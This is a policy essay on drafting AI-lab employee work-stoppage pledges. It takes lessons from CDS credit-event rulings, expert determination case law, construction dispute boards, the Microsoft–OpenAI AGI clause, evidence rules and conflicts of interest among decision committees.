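| Date | What the lab does | Who knows | Problem with using this stage as the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Executives approve a launch on 13 April after three days of testing, subject to a security review | Some staff | The lab may still add tests or cancel the launch |
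| 16 March | The lab signs a contract to supply the model through a cloud company, with a right to withdraw if the review finds a serious flaw | The lab and the cloud company | Pledgers may never see the contract |
| 13 April | The lab releases the model | Everyone | It is too late to prevent the release |

The executives made a decision on 2 March in the ordinary sense of the word. A pledger who wants to keep working could say that a decision subject to review isn't final, or that nobody has decided anything until the lab is committed to a customer. The Ardagh panel's reasoning would support one of the March dates, because an agreement counted even with conditions outstanding. The arguments for "no" would support 13 April.

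The six weeks between approval and release are about as long as the gap between Ardagh's request for consents and the completion of its restructuring. The date affected how much CDS traders paid or received, but for pledgers it determines whether they stop work while the lab can still change its plans.

The date of the event can also determine who has to stop. An engineer who withdraws her signature on 20 March would be bound by an event on 2 or 16 March but not by one on 13 April. The pledge should therefore state that it binds everyone whose signature was valid on the date of the event, even if the decider announces its finding weeks later. Otherwise people could escape the promise by withdrawing while the committee deliberates.

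A drafter who wants to prevent the release could replace "decides to deploy" with a specific step, such as executives approving a launch date that leaves less than two weeks for the test. Release without the full test could be a second trigger, in case the approval stays secret. The pledge should say what happens if the lab later cancels the launch. A credit event still counts if the restructuring falls through, but most pledgers would want to go back to work once the lab did what they asked.

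### The words or the purpose

A literal reading follows the ordinary meaning of the words, and a purposive reading follows what the people who wrote them were trying to achieve. English courts use both. In a passage that Linklaters and Kleinberg Kaplan quote, Lord Clarke explained that if a contract has two possible meanings, a court may prefer the one that fits business common sense. But judges keep closer to the words of ISDA's standard contracts, because thousands of traders who never negotiated with each other need to be sure of their rights and obligations. The arguments in both reviews drew on this principle, and both panels gave weight to certainty.

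Pledgers have a similar need. They work at different companies, most of them will never meet, and the text is the only thing they have all agreed to. An employee who risks her job should be able to read it and know what she has promised. A text's purpose may also be harder to identify than the meaning of its words. In the Ardagh review, one side claimed that CDS should signal financial distress early, and the other that they should not trigger until a loss is nearly certain. The reviewers had no data or expert evidence to help them choose. Pledgers could disagree just as much about whether they wanted to delay one model or slow the whole industry.

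The argument for considering a pledge's purpose is that no list of triggers covers everything. Clifford Chance concedes that the line between a credit event and a near miss can look "arbitrary", because there are almost endless ways to restructure a debt. The same is true of releasing a model. A lab might hand an untested model to a partner company, which then puts it on the market. If the pledge covers only a release "by the lab", someone reading it literally would decide that the trigger had not occurred, although the public faces the same danger. Like the hedged bondholders in *Novo Banco*, the pledgers would have prepared for the danger but named the wrong company.

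The panel's inference from the missing word "transfer" would also be less reliable for a pledge. Experts drafted the ISDA definitions carefully and traders review them continually, so an omission is probably deliberate. A few volunteers writing a pledge may have forgotten about partner companies. A decider who assumed every omission was deliberate would miss triggers the volunteers had meant to include.

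A drafter could make the wording binding whenever it has one reasonable meaning, and add a short statement of purpose for the decider to use when it has two. This approach would settle whether "release" includes a free trial for 10,000 users, but it would not stretch "by the lab" to cover a release by someone else. The drafter should cover partners expressly, for example with "by the lab or by anyone it supplies with the model". A catch-all such as "or any similar step" would be as unreliable here as in a force majeure clause.

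## Using an expert panel: expert determination and the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement

Clear wording helps only if the person deciding can apply it. Suppose a pledge requires its signers to stop work once their lab has a model that "can break into a hospital network without human help". The barristers who reviewed Ardagh's restructuring could have interpreted "without human help", but they could not have tested the model. Companies that expect a technical dispute often agree in advance to let a specialist settle it, which lawyers call expert determination.

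### A narrow question for an accountant

In 2016 Informa agreed to buy the media company Penton for $1.46 billion in cash and $100 million in shares. The sale created tax deductions whose value the two sides had agreed to share. Informa wanted to apply $40 million of the deductions to the period before the sale, which meant paying the seller about $600,000. Applying them to the period after the sale would have meant paying about $16 million.

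The contract sent such disputes to the accounting firm Ernst & Young. The two sides agreed on the exact question and on which accountants would answer it, but the seller wanted to show the accountants term sheets from the negotiations, and Informa objected. Laster (2018), in *Penton Business Media Holdings, LLC v. Informa PLC*, ruled for Informa. An arbitrator could have decided what evidence to consider, but an expert has only the powers the contract grants. This contract required Ernst & Young to act "as an accounting expert only and not as an arbitrator" and to ignore outside evidence.

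An arbitrator, like a private judge, hears both sides, rules on facts and law, and can award damages. An expert usually answers one factual question using specialist knowledge, with much less procedure. Ernst & Young would receive one written presentation and one reply from each side, hold no hearings, and explain its answer in writing within 45 days.

Experts may also do their own investigating unless the contract forbids it, as this one did. Laster describes a 1910 case in which Omaha had agreed to buy a waterworks at a price set by a panel of engineers. The panel examined the company's books with nobody from the city present. That would have invalidated an arbitration award, but the US Supreme Court let the valuation stand because experts may inform themselves from any source. This freedom would be useful for a pledge because a lab that never signed the pledge may not attend a hearing.

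The distinction came from English law. In *Leeds v Burrows* (1810), which Laster cites, a defendant had promised to pay whatever certain referees decided some goods were worth. The court appointed people to settle the account but would not impose arbitration, because the parties "had not contemplated" submitting their differences to arbitrators. The test was what the parties had intended, and Delaware courts still look for that intent in the contract. The answer may be different in other states, since 24 states keep the distinction and 22 have lost it, according to a survey that Laster mentions.

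Careless wording can give an expert more power than the parties expected. *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Stillfront Midco AB* (Traynor, 2026) concerned the sale of the video-game company Kixeye, whose former owners could receive up to $30 million extra if its profits were high enough. They accused the buyer of cutting marketing in bad faith to keep profits down. The contract called the accounting firm checking the figures an "Arbitrator", and the owners' representative had accepted in the lower court that this meant arbitration. The Delaware Supreme Court held the representative to that concession, so an accountant decided the bad-faith claim as well as the profit figures, and he rejected the claim. The contract gave him 30 days, but his award came about 16 months after the parties hired his firm.

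In August 2026, a lower Delaware court reached a different result, holding that an accountant could settle only the accounting questions even though the contract called the accountant's decision an "arbitration award" (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Decision Drawing Line Between Expert and Arbitrator*, 2026). A pledge drafter should state that the decider is an expert, write out the question, and list anything the expert may not decide.

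### When a court will reopen the answer

Courts rarely reconsider an expert's factual findings. In Delaware, a valuation stands unless the appraiser acted in bad faith with one side, or that side tainted the result, for instance by supplying false information. The parties can agree to other grounds for challenging the result. The law firm Stradley Ronon describes a contract that made an accountant's answer final except for "manifest error", meaning an obvious mistake.

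An expert can also exceed the instructions. In a 2003 case, appraisers valuing an insurance loss included items that the policy excluded. The Delaware Supreme Court let the insurer challenge the award, because appraisers may decide the value of a loss but not what the policy covers.

The same court took this further in a dispute between the drug developer Kiromic and a former director, Jason Terrell. Terrell claimed options on about a million shares under two early agreements. Kiromic argued that a third agreement had cancelled those options and left him with options on 14,285 shares. The third agreement required any dispute about its meaning to go to a committee of Kiromic's board, whose decision would be "final and binding". The committee ruled for Kiromic without giving reasons, and the trial judge dismissed Terrell's claim a week later.

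Traynor (2023), in *Terrell v. Kiromic Biopharma, Inc*, reversed that dismissal. The committee was entitled to answer first, but a court then had to interpret the agreement without deferring to the committee, because it had decided only legal questions and its three directors had no known legal training and owed duties to the company. Traynor contrasted this with an appraiser's valuation, where the expert knows more about the subject than the judge.

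The drafter of a pledge can borrow this division of labour even if no court ever hears a dispute about the pledge. Pledgers have good reason to accept a security researcher's finding that a model broke into a test network, but much less reason to accept her opinion on whether a "release" includes a free trial, since she knows no more about that than they do.

### Boards that follow the building work

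Experts hired after a dispute starts need time to learn the facts. In construction, the client and the builder can instead appoint a standing dispute board, usually of one or three people, near the start of the project. The board visits the site, meets both sides every few months and gives an opinion when they disagree. Its decisions are binding under some contracts and only recommendations under others.

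The first formal dispute board served on the second bore of Colorado's Eisenhower Tunnel, according to Glover (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Dispute Boards*. Claims over the first bore had cost the state about $50 million. For the second, which went out to bid in 1975, two engineers and a lawyer sat on the board. They had nothing to decide for more than two years and eventually dealt with four minor claims, the largest for $550,000.

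Glover gathers figures from several studies. The largest survey is the *2024 Dispute Boards International Survey* (Nazzini and Macedo Moreira, 2024), a King's College London project.

| Who gathered the evidence | What they looked at | How often parties accepted the board's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute Resolution Board Foundation, 2018 | 512 decisions and recommendations from 231 projects | Parties complied with 66% at once and took 6% to arbitration; arbitrators overturned seven |
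| California's transport department | 1,182 disputed issues | The department accepted 57% of the recommendations against it, and contractors accepted 44% |
| Colorado researchers, using Florida's figures for 2016–2022 | 63 claims | Parties accepted 39 and rejected 22 |
| King's College London, 2024 | 213 respondents' accounts of their own experience | Parties complied with binding decisions "most of the time", and most respondents saw later litigation or arbitration in at most 10% of cases |

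The foundation promotes dispute boards, and Glover was its president when he wrote the article. He also sat on the steering committee for the King's College survey, and most of the survey's respondents were individuals who work with dispute boards. California's figures are more informative because they show what the losing side did. Between them, the department and the contractors accepted about half of the recommendations that went against them.

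A finding under a pledge would resemble those recommendations, since nobody could force a pledger to stop work. If half of the pledgers who disagreed with a finding ignored it, the stoppage could fail. But pledgers may be more willing to comply than builders, who have money at stake when they lose, because many pledgers would presumably have signed in order to act on a finding that the trigger had occurred.

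A standing board could follow labs much as dispute boards follow building work. It would review each new safety policy and model release, meet pledgers every three months, and answer questions about planned changes before anyone had to decide whether to stop work. In a 2010 survey by the foundation, 81% of respondents who had used boards informally thought this had helped avoid disputes. But unless the lab cooperated, the board would see far less than one with access to a building site.

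Keeping a board on retainer need not cost much. The most common retainer in the King's College survey was less than $25,000 a year for the whole board. Split among 500 pledgers, that is less than $50 each, although AI specialists might charge more and investigations would cost extra. Even so, cost was among the main reasons companies gave for leaving boards out of their contracts.

### The AGI clause

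Microsoft and OpenAI once made part of their partnership depend on whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology when OpenAI achieved AGI.

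The charter's definition leaves a lot to judgement, such as which work counts and how to compare it. According to a December 2024 report by The Information, which Willison quotes, a 2023 agreement used a financial test instead. Under that agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. An accountant could check whether OpenAI had earned that amount, but deciding whether its systems could earn it would still require a forecast.

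At first OpenAI could declare AGI alone. The companies changed this in October 2025. Under the new agreement, which Microsoft (2025) summarised in a joint statement, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration that OpenAI made. Much depended on the panel's answer:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
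- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its exclusive right to host OpenAI's programming interface, would last until AGI.

Microsoft's rights to models and products no longer depended on the panel. They would run to 2032 and include models built after AGI.

The joint statement does not explain who would sit on the panel, who would appoint its members, what evidence they would see, or how long they would have. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* adds that the companies had not published the panel's criteria or their definition of AGI. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) published another joint statement confirming that the contractual definition and process were unchanged.

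Two months later the companies amended the agreement again. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that the AGI clause was gone, which seems right, though the companies have not published the contract. There is no public record of the panel deciding anything.

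The panel's role was to check any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, and the published terms mention no way for anyone else to raise the question. This protected Microsoft against a false trigger but not against a missed one, though OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI because its payments would stop. A lab has no such reason to announce that it has met the condition of a pledge, so the pledgers themselves must be able to put the question to the experts.

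The companies could also replace the milestone with a date because they mainly needed to know how long the payments and rights would last. Pledgers can't do the same, because a promise to stop work in 2030 would apply whether or not a lab had built something dangerous. Pledgers could still copy the fallback date from the 2025 agreement and let the pledge lapse in 2030 if no trigger event has occurred by then.

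### Which decider suits which trigger

Outside experts, a standing board and a committee like the DCs in the CDS market would each handle some triggers better than others.

| Trigger | Outside experts | Standing board | DC-style committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technical threshold: a model passes a test of hacking skills | Can run the test if they get access to the model | Knows how earlier models did, but may lack the equipment to test a new one | Has to rely on someone else's test |
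| A broken promise: a lab replaces a test it had promised | Can compare the two tests | Has followed the policy and how the lab applied it | Can interpret the promise, but starts with less background |
| A harmful incident: a model helps shut down a hospital | Can trace what the model did | Can start at once, but may not know about hospitals | Can judge whether the harm was serious enough |

Experts are best suited to deciding the technical threshold, provided that the drafter asks them a question as precise as the one put to Ernst & Young. Asking "Is the model dangerous at hacking?" would leave them to choose the threshold. A better question is "Did the model complete at least five of ten runs of version 2 of the named test, within eight hours each and with its safeguards switched off?" However, tests become outdated. If the experts switch to a better one on their own, a pledger who wants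 to keep working can object, as the insurer did, that the experts exceeded their instructions. The group that maintains the pledge's definitions should therefore also keep the test up to date.

Deciding whether a lab has broken a promise takes more interpretation. Suppose a lab has promised "two weeks of bioweapon testing" and replaces it with four days of automated tests that cover more ground. A biologist can judge whether the new tests are as good, but not whether the promise was about time or quality. A standing board would know how the lab had described the testing, and could have warned pledgers that the wording was unclear. If the board and the pledgers still disagree, a larger committee's vote may carry more weight than the opinion of three people.

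For a harmful incident, the drafter could divide the work between the experts and the committee. For example, criminals might use a lab's model to attack a hospital, forcing it to turn patients away for two days. Security experts would establish whether the model wrote the malicious code and whether the attack would probably have succeeded without it. The committee would then decide whether two days of cancelled care is the "serious harm" that the pledge requires. It should accept the experts' findings unless they made an obvious mistake, acted in bad faith or answered the wrong question. Otherwise, members who dislike the result could reopen the technical findings.

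### Who appoints the experts

Informa and the seller named Ernst & Young in their contract and included a method for choosing a replacement. The Kixeye contract required a recognised accounting firm that both sides accepted and that had no "material relationship" with either of them or with Kixeye. In construction, the client and the builder usually help choose the board, sometimes through an outside institution. Individual respondents to the King's College survey reported this for 88% of their boards.

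A pledge has no opposing party whose agreement would make the choice of experts credible. If the pledgers alone choose them, managers and colleagues who declined to sign may dismiss the experts as campaigners. An AI safety organisation would know whom to appoint but would face the same suspicion. A government testing institute might have better access to models, but pledgers could not easily rely on it if the government had ordered the release in question.

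An institution that appoints arbitrators and dispute boards would be easier for both sides to accept, because it has no stake in AI. The International Chamber of Commerce, for example, has its own dispute board rules. Such an institution might not want to be involved in a work stoppage, and it would probably know few AI researchers, so the pledge's organisers should give it a list of candidates.

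The organisers could collect the names of 24 possible panel members before the pledge opens, half nominated by people who plan to sign and half by sceptics. Each group could then strike out six, leaving at least 12 that neither had rejected. When a question arose, the institution would choose three of them whose skills suited the trigger. The organisers should invite the labs to nominate and strike names as sceptics. If the labs refuse, employees who have declined to sign could take their place.

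Finding 24 suitable people may be hard. When a researcher asked 45 construction clients in Indonesia why they were reluctant to use dispute boards, the main reason was a lack of trusted and respected candidates. Many people who can test an advanced AI model have worked for a lab, accepted its funding or publicly taken a side on AI risk. The organisers could widen the search to fields such as computer security, biosecurity and accident investigation, and pair those experts with someone who knows how the models work.

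The rules should also specify which relationships disqualify an expert. The Kixeye contract covered relationships with the companies but did not mention their lawyers. After losing, the former owners' representative complained that the accountant's firm had undisclosed dealings with the buyer's law firm, but Traynor upheld the award. A pledge could require candidates to disclose their links to labs, investors, campaign groups and law firms before either side strikes names.

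## Deciding what evidence counts: public and confidential information

Even trusted experts need evidence, and a lab that never signed the pledge has no duty to give them any. Some of its employees may know what happened, but their confidentiality agreements usually forbid them to tell outsiders. The drafter has to decide whether the experts may rely on documents that most pledgers will never see. The CDS market's committees may not rely on confidential documents, though work on an exception began in July 2026.

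### Which sources qualify

A Determinations Committee (DC) may base a finding only on information that is already public or that it could lawfully publish on its website. Whoever submits a question about a credit event must also provide some "publicly available information". ISDA's *2014 Credit Derivatives Definitions* (2014) define this as information that "reasonably confirms any of the facts relevant" to the event and comes from one of these sources:

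- news reports in at least two public sources, unless the contract sets a different number
- the company itself, or a trustee or bank that administers its debt
- an order of a court or regulator, or a document that someone has filed with a court, regulator or stock exchange

The definitions name thirteen news sources, including Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times, and also accept the main business press of the company's own country and any other internationally recognised outlet. Articles behind a paywall count. An unpublished document from the company or an official file counts only if someone could publish it without breaking a law or a confidentiality agreement. The recipient may assume that the sender was free to share it. A pledge could not safely copy that assumption, because a decider who receives an internal document from a lab employee has good reason to suspect that the employee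 was not free to share it.

Linklaters explains in its 2024 review for ISDA that a committee can disregard a published report that meets the definition if it finds the report unreliable, and can give weight to other publishable information that falls outside the definition. Members may also draw inferences, for example that a bank was insolvent given that regulators took it over. Some members accept well-known facts without any evidence.

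A pledge drafter who borrows the two-source rule should tighten it, because the rule counts publications and two newspapers can satisfy it by quoting the same unnamed engineer. Suppose a decider initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a lab skipped a test, and that a newspaper is four times as likely to report this if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability to about 31%. A second report from separate sources raises it to 64%, above a 50% threshold. If the second newspaper only spoke to the same engineer, the probability stays near 31%, and a finding that the lab skipped the test would probably be a false trigger.

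Court documents need similar care because a petition counts as evidence under the CDS definition even if it contains only one side's allegations. If a pledge used the same rule, a dismissed employee could sue the lab and thereby create evidence that the trigger had occurred.

### Defaults that nobody can prove

Suppose an airline borrows $200 million from a few investment funds and misses a payment. The press reports the missed payment, but it may count as a credit event only if the loan's terms fit the definitions, and nobody outside the deal has seen the loan agreement. The committee might then be unable to find a credit event even though one had occurred. Linklaters notes that buyers were no better off under the older system of notices, which also required public information.

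Late evidence can also defeat a claim. The committee can consider only events from the 60 days before it has both a question about the event and public information about it. If the first usable information appears 70 days after the event, the buyers can no longer claim. If a pledge copied this limit, a lab could escape it by keeping an event secret for just over two months, so the pledge's time limit should run from when the evidence became available.

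The confidentiality of private loans can also reduce a CDS buyer's payout after everyone agrees that a default has happened. Many loan agreements let a lender show the documents to a possible buyer of the loan, so under the older method of settlement a CDS buyer could deliver the loan to the seller. A committee that cannot read the agreement has to leave the loan out of the auction. If the loan is worth 25% of face value and the cheapest public bond 40%, a buyer with $10 million of protection might receive $6 million instead of $7.5 million.

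Linklaters considered two remedies. A law firm could inspect the loan agreement in confidence and confirm to the committee that it met the definitions. But everyone would then depend on one firm's judgement about a point that could decide the case. The firm could not publish its full reasons, and nobody could challenge its answer. Alternatively, standard loan agreements could require the borrower to certify the relevant facts. The committee could publish the certificate, so traders would at least see what the committee relied on. Linklaters recommended neither and left the problem to a wider review of the CDS contract.

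### The July 2026 resolution

In January 2024 the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees said they might revise the requirement for public information. They paused that work in March 2025 while ISDA reorganised their governance. The new Governance Committee returned to the subject because more companies now borrow through private credit, loans that investment funds make directly, often on secret terms.

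In February 2026 the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee discussed a "behind-the-wall" library, where people who had signed non-disclosure agreements could read private debt documents, much as buyers of loans already do. Committee members worried about confidentiality and about how DC firms would handle what they learned. They also worried that traders outside the DC would think DC members had an unfair advantage.

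Minutes of the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee from 27 April record a narrower idea. The DCs would see debt documents only under suitable confidentiality agreements, and would not see broader material about a restructuring, such as advice to the company. Members had not decided whether the whole DC or only its lawyers should read the documents, and they asked a small group to propose a framework.

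On 7 July the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee instructed the DCs to draft a rule that would let them receive confidential information when deciding whether a credit event had occurred and which debts sellers must accept. Under the resolution, the DCs or their lawyers must be able to receive the information without breaching the law or the documents' confidentiality terms. Traders who want to read private documents before an auction would have to accept the same terms and perhaps sign a non-disclosure agreement. The resolution refers only to "information", so it is unclear whether the new rule will be limited to debt documents, as members had discussed in April.

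The committee's July vote only started the drafting of a rule on confidential information. In late October, the website of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees listed Governance Committee meetings for 17 September and 27 October but no draft of the rule. The drafts published for comment in the spring predate the resolution, and Linklaters' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (2026), dated 23 March, proposes changes to other parts of the rules.

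### What a lab employee may hand over

The July resolution will help only when someone has the right to share a document. A lender often has that right, and Fresenius had a contractual right to inspect Akorn. An AI lab employee usually has no right to show internal documents to a pledge committee, even one that promises to keep them secret.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A disclosure made to help decide whether several hundred people must stop work has a different purpose. The protection covers liability under trade secret law but does not clearly extend to a claim that the employee broke her confidentiality agreement. A company can also sue people who obtain its trade secrets by persuading an employee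 to break a duty of secrecy, so a pledge website that invited staff to upload internal files could expose its organisers to such a claim.

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, gives further protection to lab employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself, but they are protected only when they tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. California's general whistleblower law protects a wider group of employees who report suspected illegality, mainly to public bodies and people inside the company. Neither law lists a private pledge committee among the recipients of protected reports.

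SB 53 does make some broken promises easier to report. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a lab that skips a test it promised in its framework may also be breaking the law. A pledger who discovers this could take the evidence to her own lawyer and then to the attorney general. If the attorney general sued the lab, the complaint would probably give the decider something public to rely on, though perhaps many months after the release.

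The safest submission to a decider is a short account without attachments. "The test began on 3 May and ended on 5 May" is less likely to contain a trade secret than the test log, which may describe how the model works. But the employee could still lose her job for breaking her confidentiality agreement, and a short account gives the decider less to check. A pledge's submission form should state both drawbacks plainly, and the organisers should have a lawyer review the form before the site opens.

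### How much weight to give each source

The table ranks the likely kinds of evidence about a lab from most to least reliable, but a good example of one kind can easily be better than a poor example of the kind above it.

| Evidence | Reliability | Delay | Legal risk to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own publications | High for an admission, much lower for a denial | SB 53 requires a report by the time a new frontier model is deployed, and large developers must publish material framework changes within 30 days | Little for an accurate statement; penalties for a materially misleading one about catastrophic risk |
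| Regulatory filings | High for facts the lab has to report, though the lab still describes them itself | Labs must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, but the reports are exempt from public records requests | Little for the lab; serious for an employee who leaks a confidential filing |
| Independent evaluators' reports | High for what the evaluators tested, but the lab often controls their access | Often weeks or months | A claim for breach of contract if they publish without permission, and loss of future access |
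| Press reports with unnamed sources | Moderate, because the decider cannot question the sources | Days or weeks | Usually low for the newspaper; dismissal or a lawsuit for an employee it quotes |
| Confidential accounts from employees | From very high to very low, depending on what the employee saw herself | Hours or days | Dismissal or a lawsuit |

Confidential accounts rank lowest because the decider may not know whether the author of an anonymous message saw the test or heard about it secondhand. But a confidential account from a named engineer who ran the test, and whom the decider can question, deserves more weight than most newspaper articles. It may also be the only evidence available before a release, when a stoppage could still make a difference.

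The lab's publications also have gaps. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, though they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. If a passage about bioweapon testing is redacted, the decider should treat it as missing evidence, not as proof that the lab skipped the test, and look for another source.

A strict rule about what evidence counts can undo the pledgers' choice of a low standard of proof. Pledgers who worry more about missing a real trigger than about acting on a false one might require only a 25% probability that the trigger has occurred. But if their pledge excludes the one log that shows what happened, the probability based on the remaining evidence may never get near 25%.

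### One test log under three evidence rules

Suppose a pledge is triggered if a lab releases a major model without two weeks of bioweapon testing. The lab releases one on 1 June, with a report stating only that the lab tested the model for biological risks. An engineer who signed the pledge has seen an internal log of three days of tests. She does not know whether an outside contractor tested the model for the other eleven days.

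| Evidence rule | The lab tested for only three days | A contractor did the other eleven days |
|---|---|---|
| Public information only | "Not proven", so the trigger is missed | "Not proven", so pledgers rightly keep working |
| A lawyer reviews the log under seal | Yes, correctly | Yes, a false trigger |
| The lab certifies how long it tested | An honest lab admits the breach; a dishonest one causes a missed trigger | No, correctly |

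A rule that allows only public evidence mostly produces missed triggers, because labs keep their test logs private. It can also produce false triggers if the press gets the story wrong, as might happen with the two newspapers that relied on one source. The rule's advantage is that anyone can see such a mistake. If the decider publishes a finding that relies on those articles, the contractor or the lab can reply before pledgers stop work.

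Sealed review finds events that the public cannot see, but employees choose which documents to send the lawyer. Here the log is genuine and the lawyer reads it correctly, yet her answer is wrong in the second case. Because she cannot publish the log, the contractor may never learn that she overlooked its work. Linklaters' objection to a confidential finding by one law firm is stronger for a pledge, because pledgers would have to risk their jobs on a document they could not inspect. A CDS trader who doubts the finding can read the document if its terms allow and he signs a non-disclosure agreement.

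Certification works if the lab tells the truth. Admissions are credible because the lab has no reason to invent them. Denials are weaker evidence, but SB 53 gives them some value because it bars large developers from making materially misleading statements about compliance with their own frameworks. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, and $1 million is small for a leading lab. Unlike a borrower under the loan terms that Linklaters imagined, the lab has not agreed to certify anything to the pledgers and may decline. OpenAI, for example, did not confirm whether the Hugging Face break-in had crossed its own safety threshold.

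Asking the lab before completing a sealed review would prevent the false trigger in the example. The lawyer would ask for the dates of all bioweapon testing, including any by contractors, and allow three working days for an answer. But a request that arrives just after one engineer opened the log could reveal who had spoken. The decider should therefore send every lab the same questions after every major release, whether or not anyone has complained.

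Having two law firms work separately would answer part of Linklaters' objection. Each would report whether the evidence established the length of the test, and the decider would accept the sealed evidence only if they agreed. The decider could publish the questions, the lawyers' answers and the kinds of document they read, without publishing the documents. It should also follow the Governance Committee's April discussion and limit the review to a few kinds of record, such as test logs and launch approvals, because private messages in which staff call their managers reckless would take longer to read and prove less.

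None of this makes it lawful for an employee to hand over a log. Unless the lab consents or she has a clear legal right to share it, the lawyers might have only her short account, which is weak evidence for a walkout. The pledge could let a sealed finding trigger a joint demand for the test dates, and allow a walkout only for events that the decider can prove in public.

A drafter can avoid much of the problem by choosing a trigger that outsiders can observe. For example, pledgers could promise to act if a lab releases a major model and does not publish, within seven days, a signed statement giving the dates of a two-week bioweapon test. The decider would only need to look for the statement. A lab that had run the test could publish the dates in an afternoon, but a lab that refused on principle would trigger the pledge even if it had tested properly. A lab could also publish false dates,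 so the pledge should have a second trigger for a statement that is proven false.

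## Guarding the decision against interested deciders and engineered events

Even when outsiders can check a trigger, such as a missing statement of test dates, the people who decide whether it has occurred may gain or lose from the answer. Someone may also arrange events to fit the pledge's wording, or narrowly miss it, in a way the pledgers never intended. Traders in credit default swaps have argued about both problems for more than a decade.

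### Voting on their own contracts

In March 2012 a Determinations Committee (DC) of fifteen financial firms decided that Greece's forced changes to its bonds were a credit event. Firms get onto a DC largely because they trade a lot of credit default swaps (CDS), so they may hold the contracts they rule on. *The Limits of Private Ordering Within Modern Financial Markets* (Awrey, 2015) called this an "obvious and potentially fatal structural flaw".

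A dealer may have a stake in how the DC decides, although in theory it buys as much protection as it sells and is indifferent to the outcome. Suppose a dealer has sold $500 million of protection on an airline and bought only $300 million. If the DC finds a credit event and the auction price is 30%, the dealer loses $140 million. Awrey warned that such dealers might "vote their book", voting for whichever answer suited their trades. He also thought members could exchange favours, with one firm supporting another on the airline in return for its vote on a retailer later.

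When Awrey wrote, the rules did not require member firms to keep their traders away from the vote. They also did not let a firm with a conflict of interest step aside, although they screened external reviewers for conflicts. ISDA, then the committees' secretary, did not actively monitor compliance, and Awrey doubted that a trade association would be strict with the dealers it depended on.

He had no proof that any firm had voted to benefit its own trading positions, and conceded that the information needed to test the claim was probably not public. He drew an analogy with Libor, an interest rate that banks set by reporting what they would pay to borrow. The same banks held contracts whose value depended on the rate, and in June 2012 Barclays settled with American and British authorities over manipulating it. The rate's administrator had published every bank's figure daily, so publicity alone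 did not keep the banks honest. The analogy is imperfect because, as Linklaters pointed out in its 2024 review, DC members exercise professional judgement and do not submit data. A bad legal argument may also be easier to spot than a reported borrowing cost that is slightly too low.

Traders had made similar accusations, which ISDA rejected, according to GlobalCapital's *ISDA Rejects Claims Of Voter Irregularity*. In *To the market's credit, there is no evidence* (2012), ISDA replied to an article that compared the committees to a cartel. ISDA noted that the article acknowledged having no evidence of wrongdoing, and that the dealers could not reach the 80% threshold alone. However, four dealers could block a finding and force the question to external review.

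ISDA also argued that regulators could see the votes and trading positions of the firms they supervised, and that anyone could analyse the published votes. But outsiders could not compare the votes with the firms' positions, which are confidential. A regulator could test whether firms that had sold protection voted "no" more often than firms that had bought it, but only the rare split votes would be of much use. A correlation would not prove bias, since a firm may have bought protection because it honestly believed that a credit event had occurred.

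### The 2016 safeguards

In October 2015 the committees considered stricter rules. One draft would have stopped members from discussing decisions with each other outside meetings, according to Treasury & Risk's *Credit Swaps Panel Said to Consider Conflict* (2015). When ISDA (2016) announced the final changes in January, its summary did not mention that ban. Each member firm instead had to adopt written policies that:

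- identify and manage conflicts between its DC role and its trading positions
- keep people from trading, lending and similar departments out of the decision, unless the firm is satisfied that they are independent enough
- explain how the firm decides its vote
- control the use of confidential information that it receives through the DC

These rules still let the lawyer who casts a firm's vote know how much money the firm would make or lose. They also let a trader phone her and argue for the profitable answer. Linklaters found that some firms had stricter policies and did not tell their representatives the firm's net position. But those firms could relax their policies at any time, and outsiders could not check whether they followed them. The secretary did not inspect members' compliance and had no process for punishing breaches. A regulator reminded Linklaters that the banks in the Libor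 scandal also had conflict policies.

Most of the people Linklaters consulted thought the DCs usually reached the right answer, but one said many people in the market believed that members' trading positions influenced their votes. This person thought the belief was probably wrong but said it put some investors off CDS altogether. Most of the regulators Linklaters interviewed named conflicts of interest as their main concern about the DCs, and warned that regulators' inaction did not mean they were satisfied.

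Members had some good arguments in their defence. A lawyer has professional duties, and she knows that a convenient reading of the rules today may cost her firm money in the next case. No single firm can decide the outcome. Linklaters accepted that these points had merit but replied that any member can influence a consensus, and that two or three who favour the same outcome can influence it more. Adding hedge funds would not balance the dealers, because a fund is more likely than a dealer to have bet on one side.

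### Independent members and an independent panel

Linklaters recommended adding up to three voting members with no ties to any firm that trades CDS, such as retired judges. One of them would chair the meetings. Some people feared the market's experts would "bamboozle" the newcomers, while others feared the experts would defer to the newcomers too much. Linklaters thought a former judge would have experience with complicated evidence and competing arguments.

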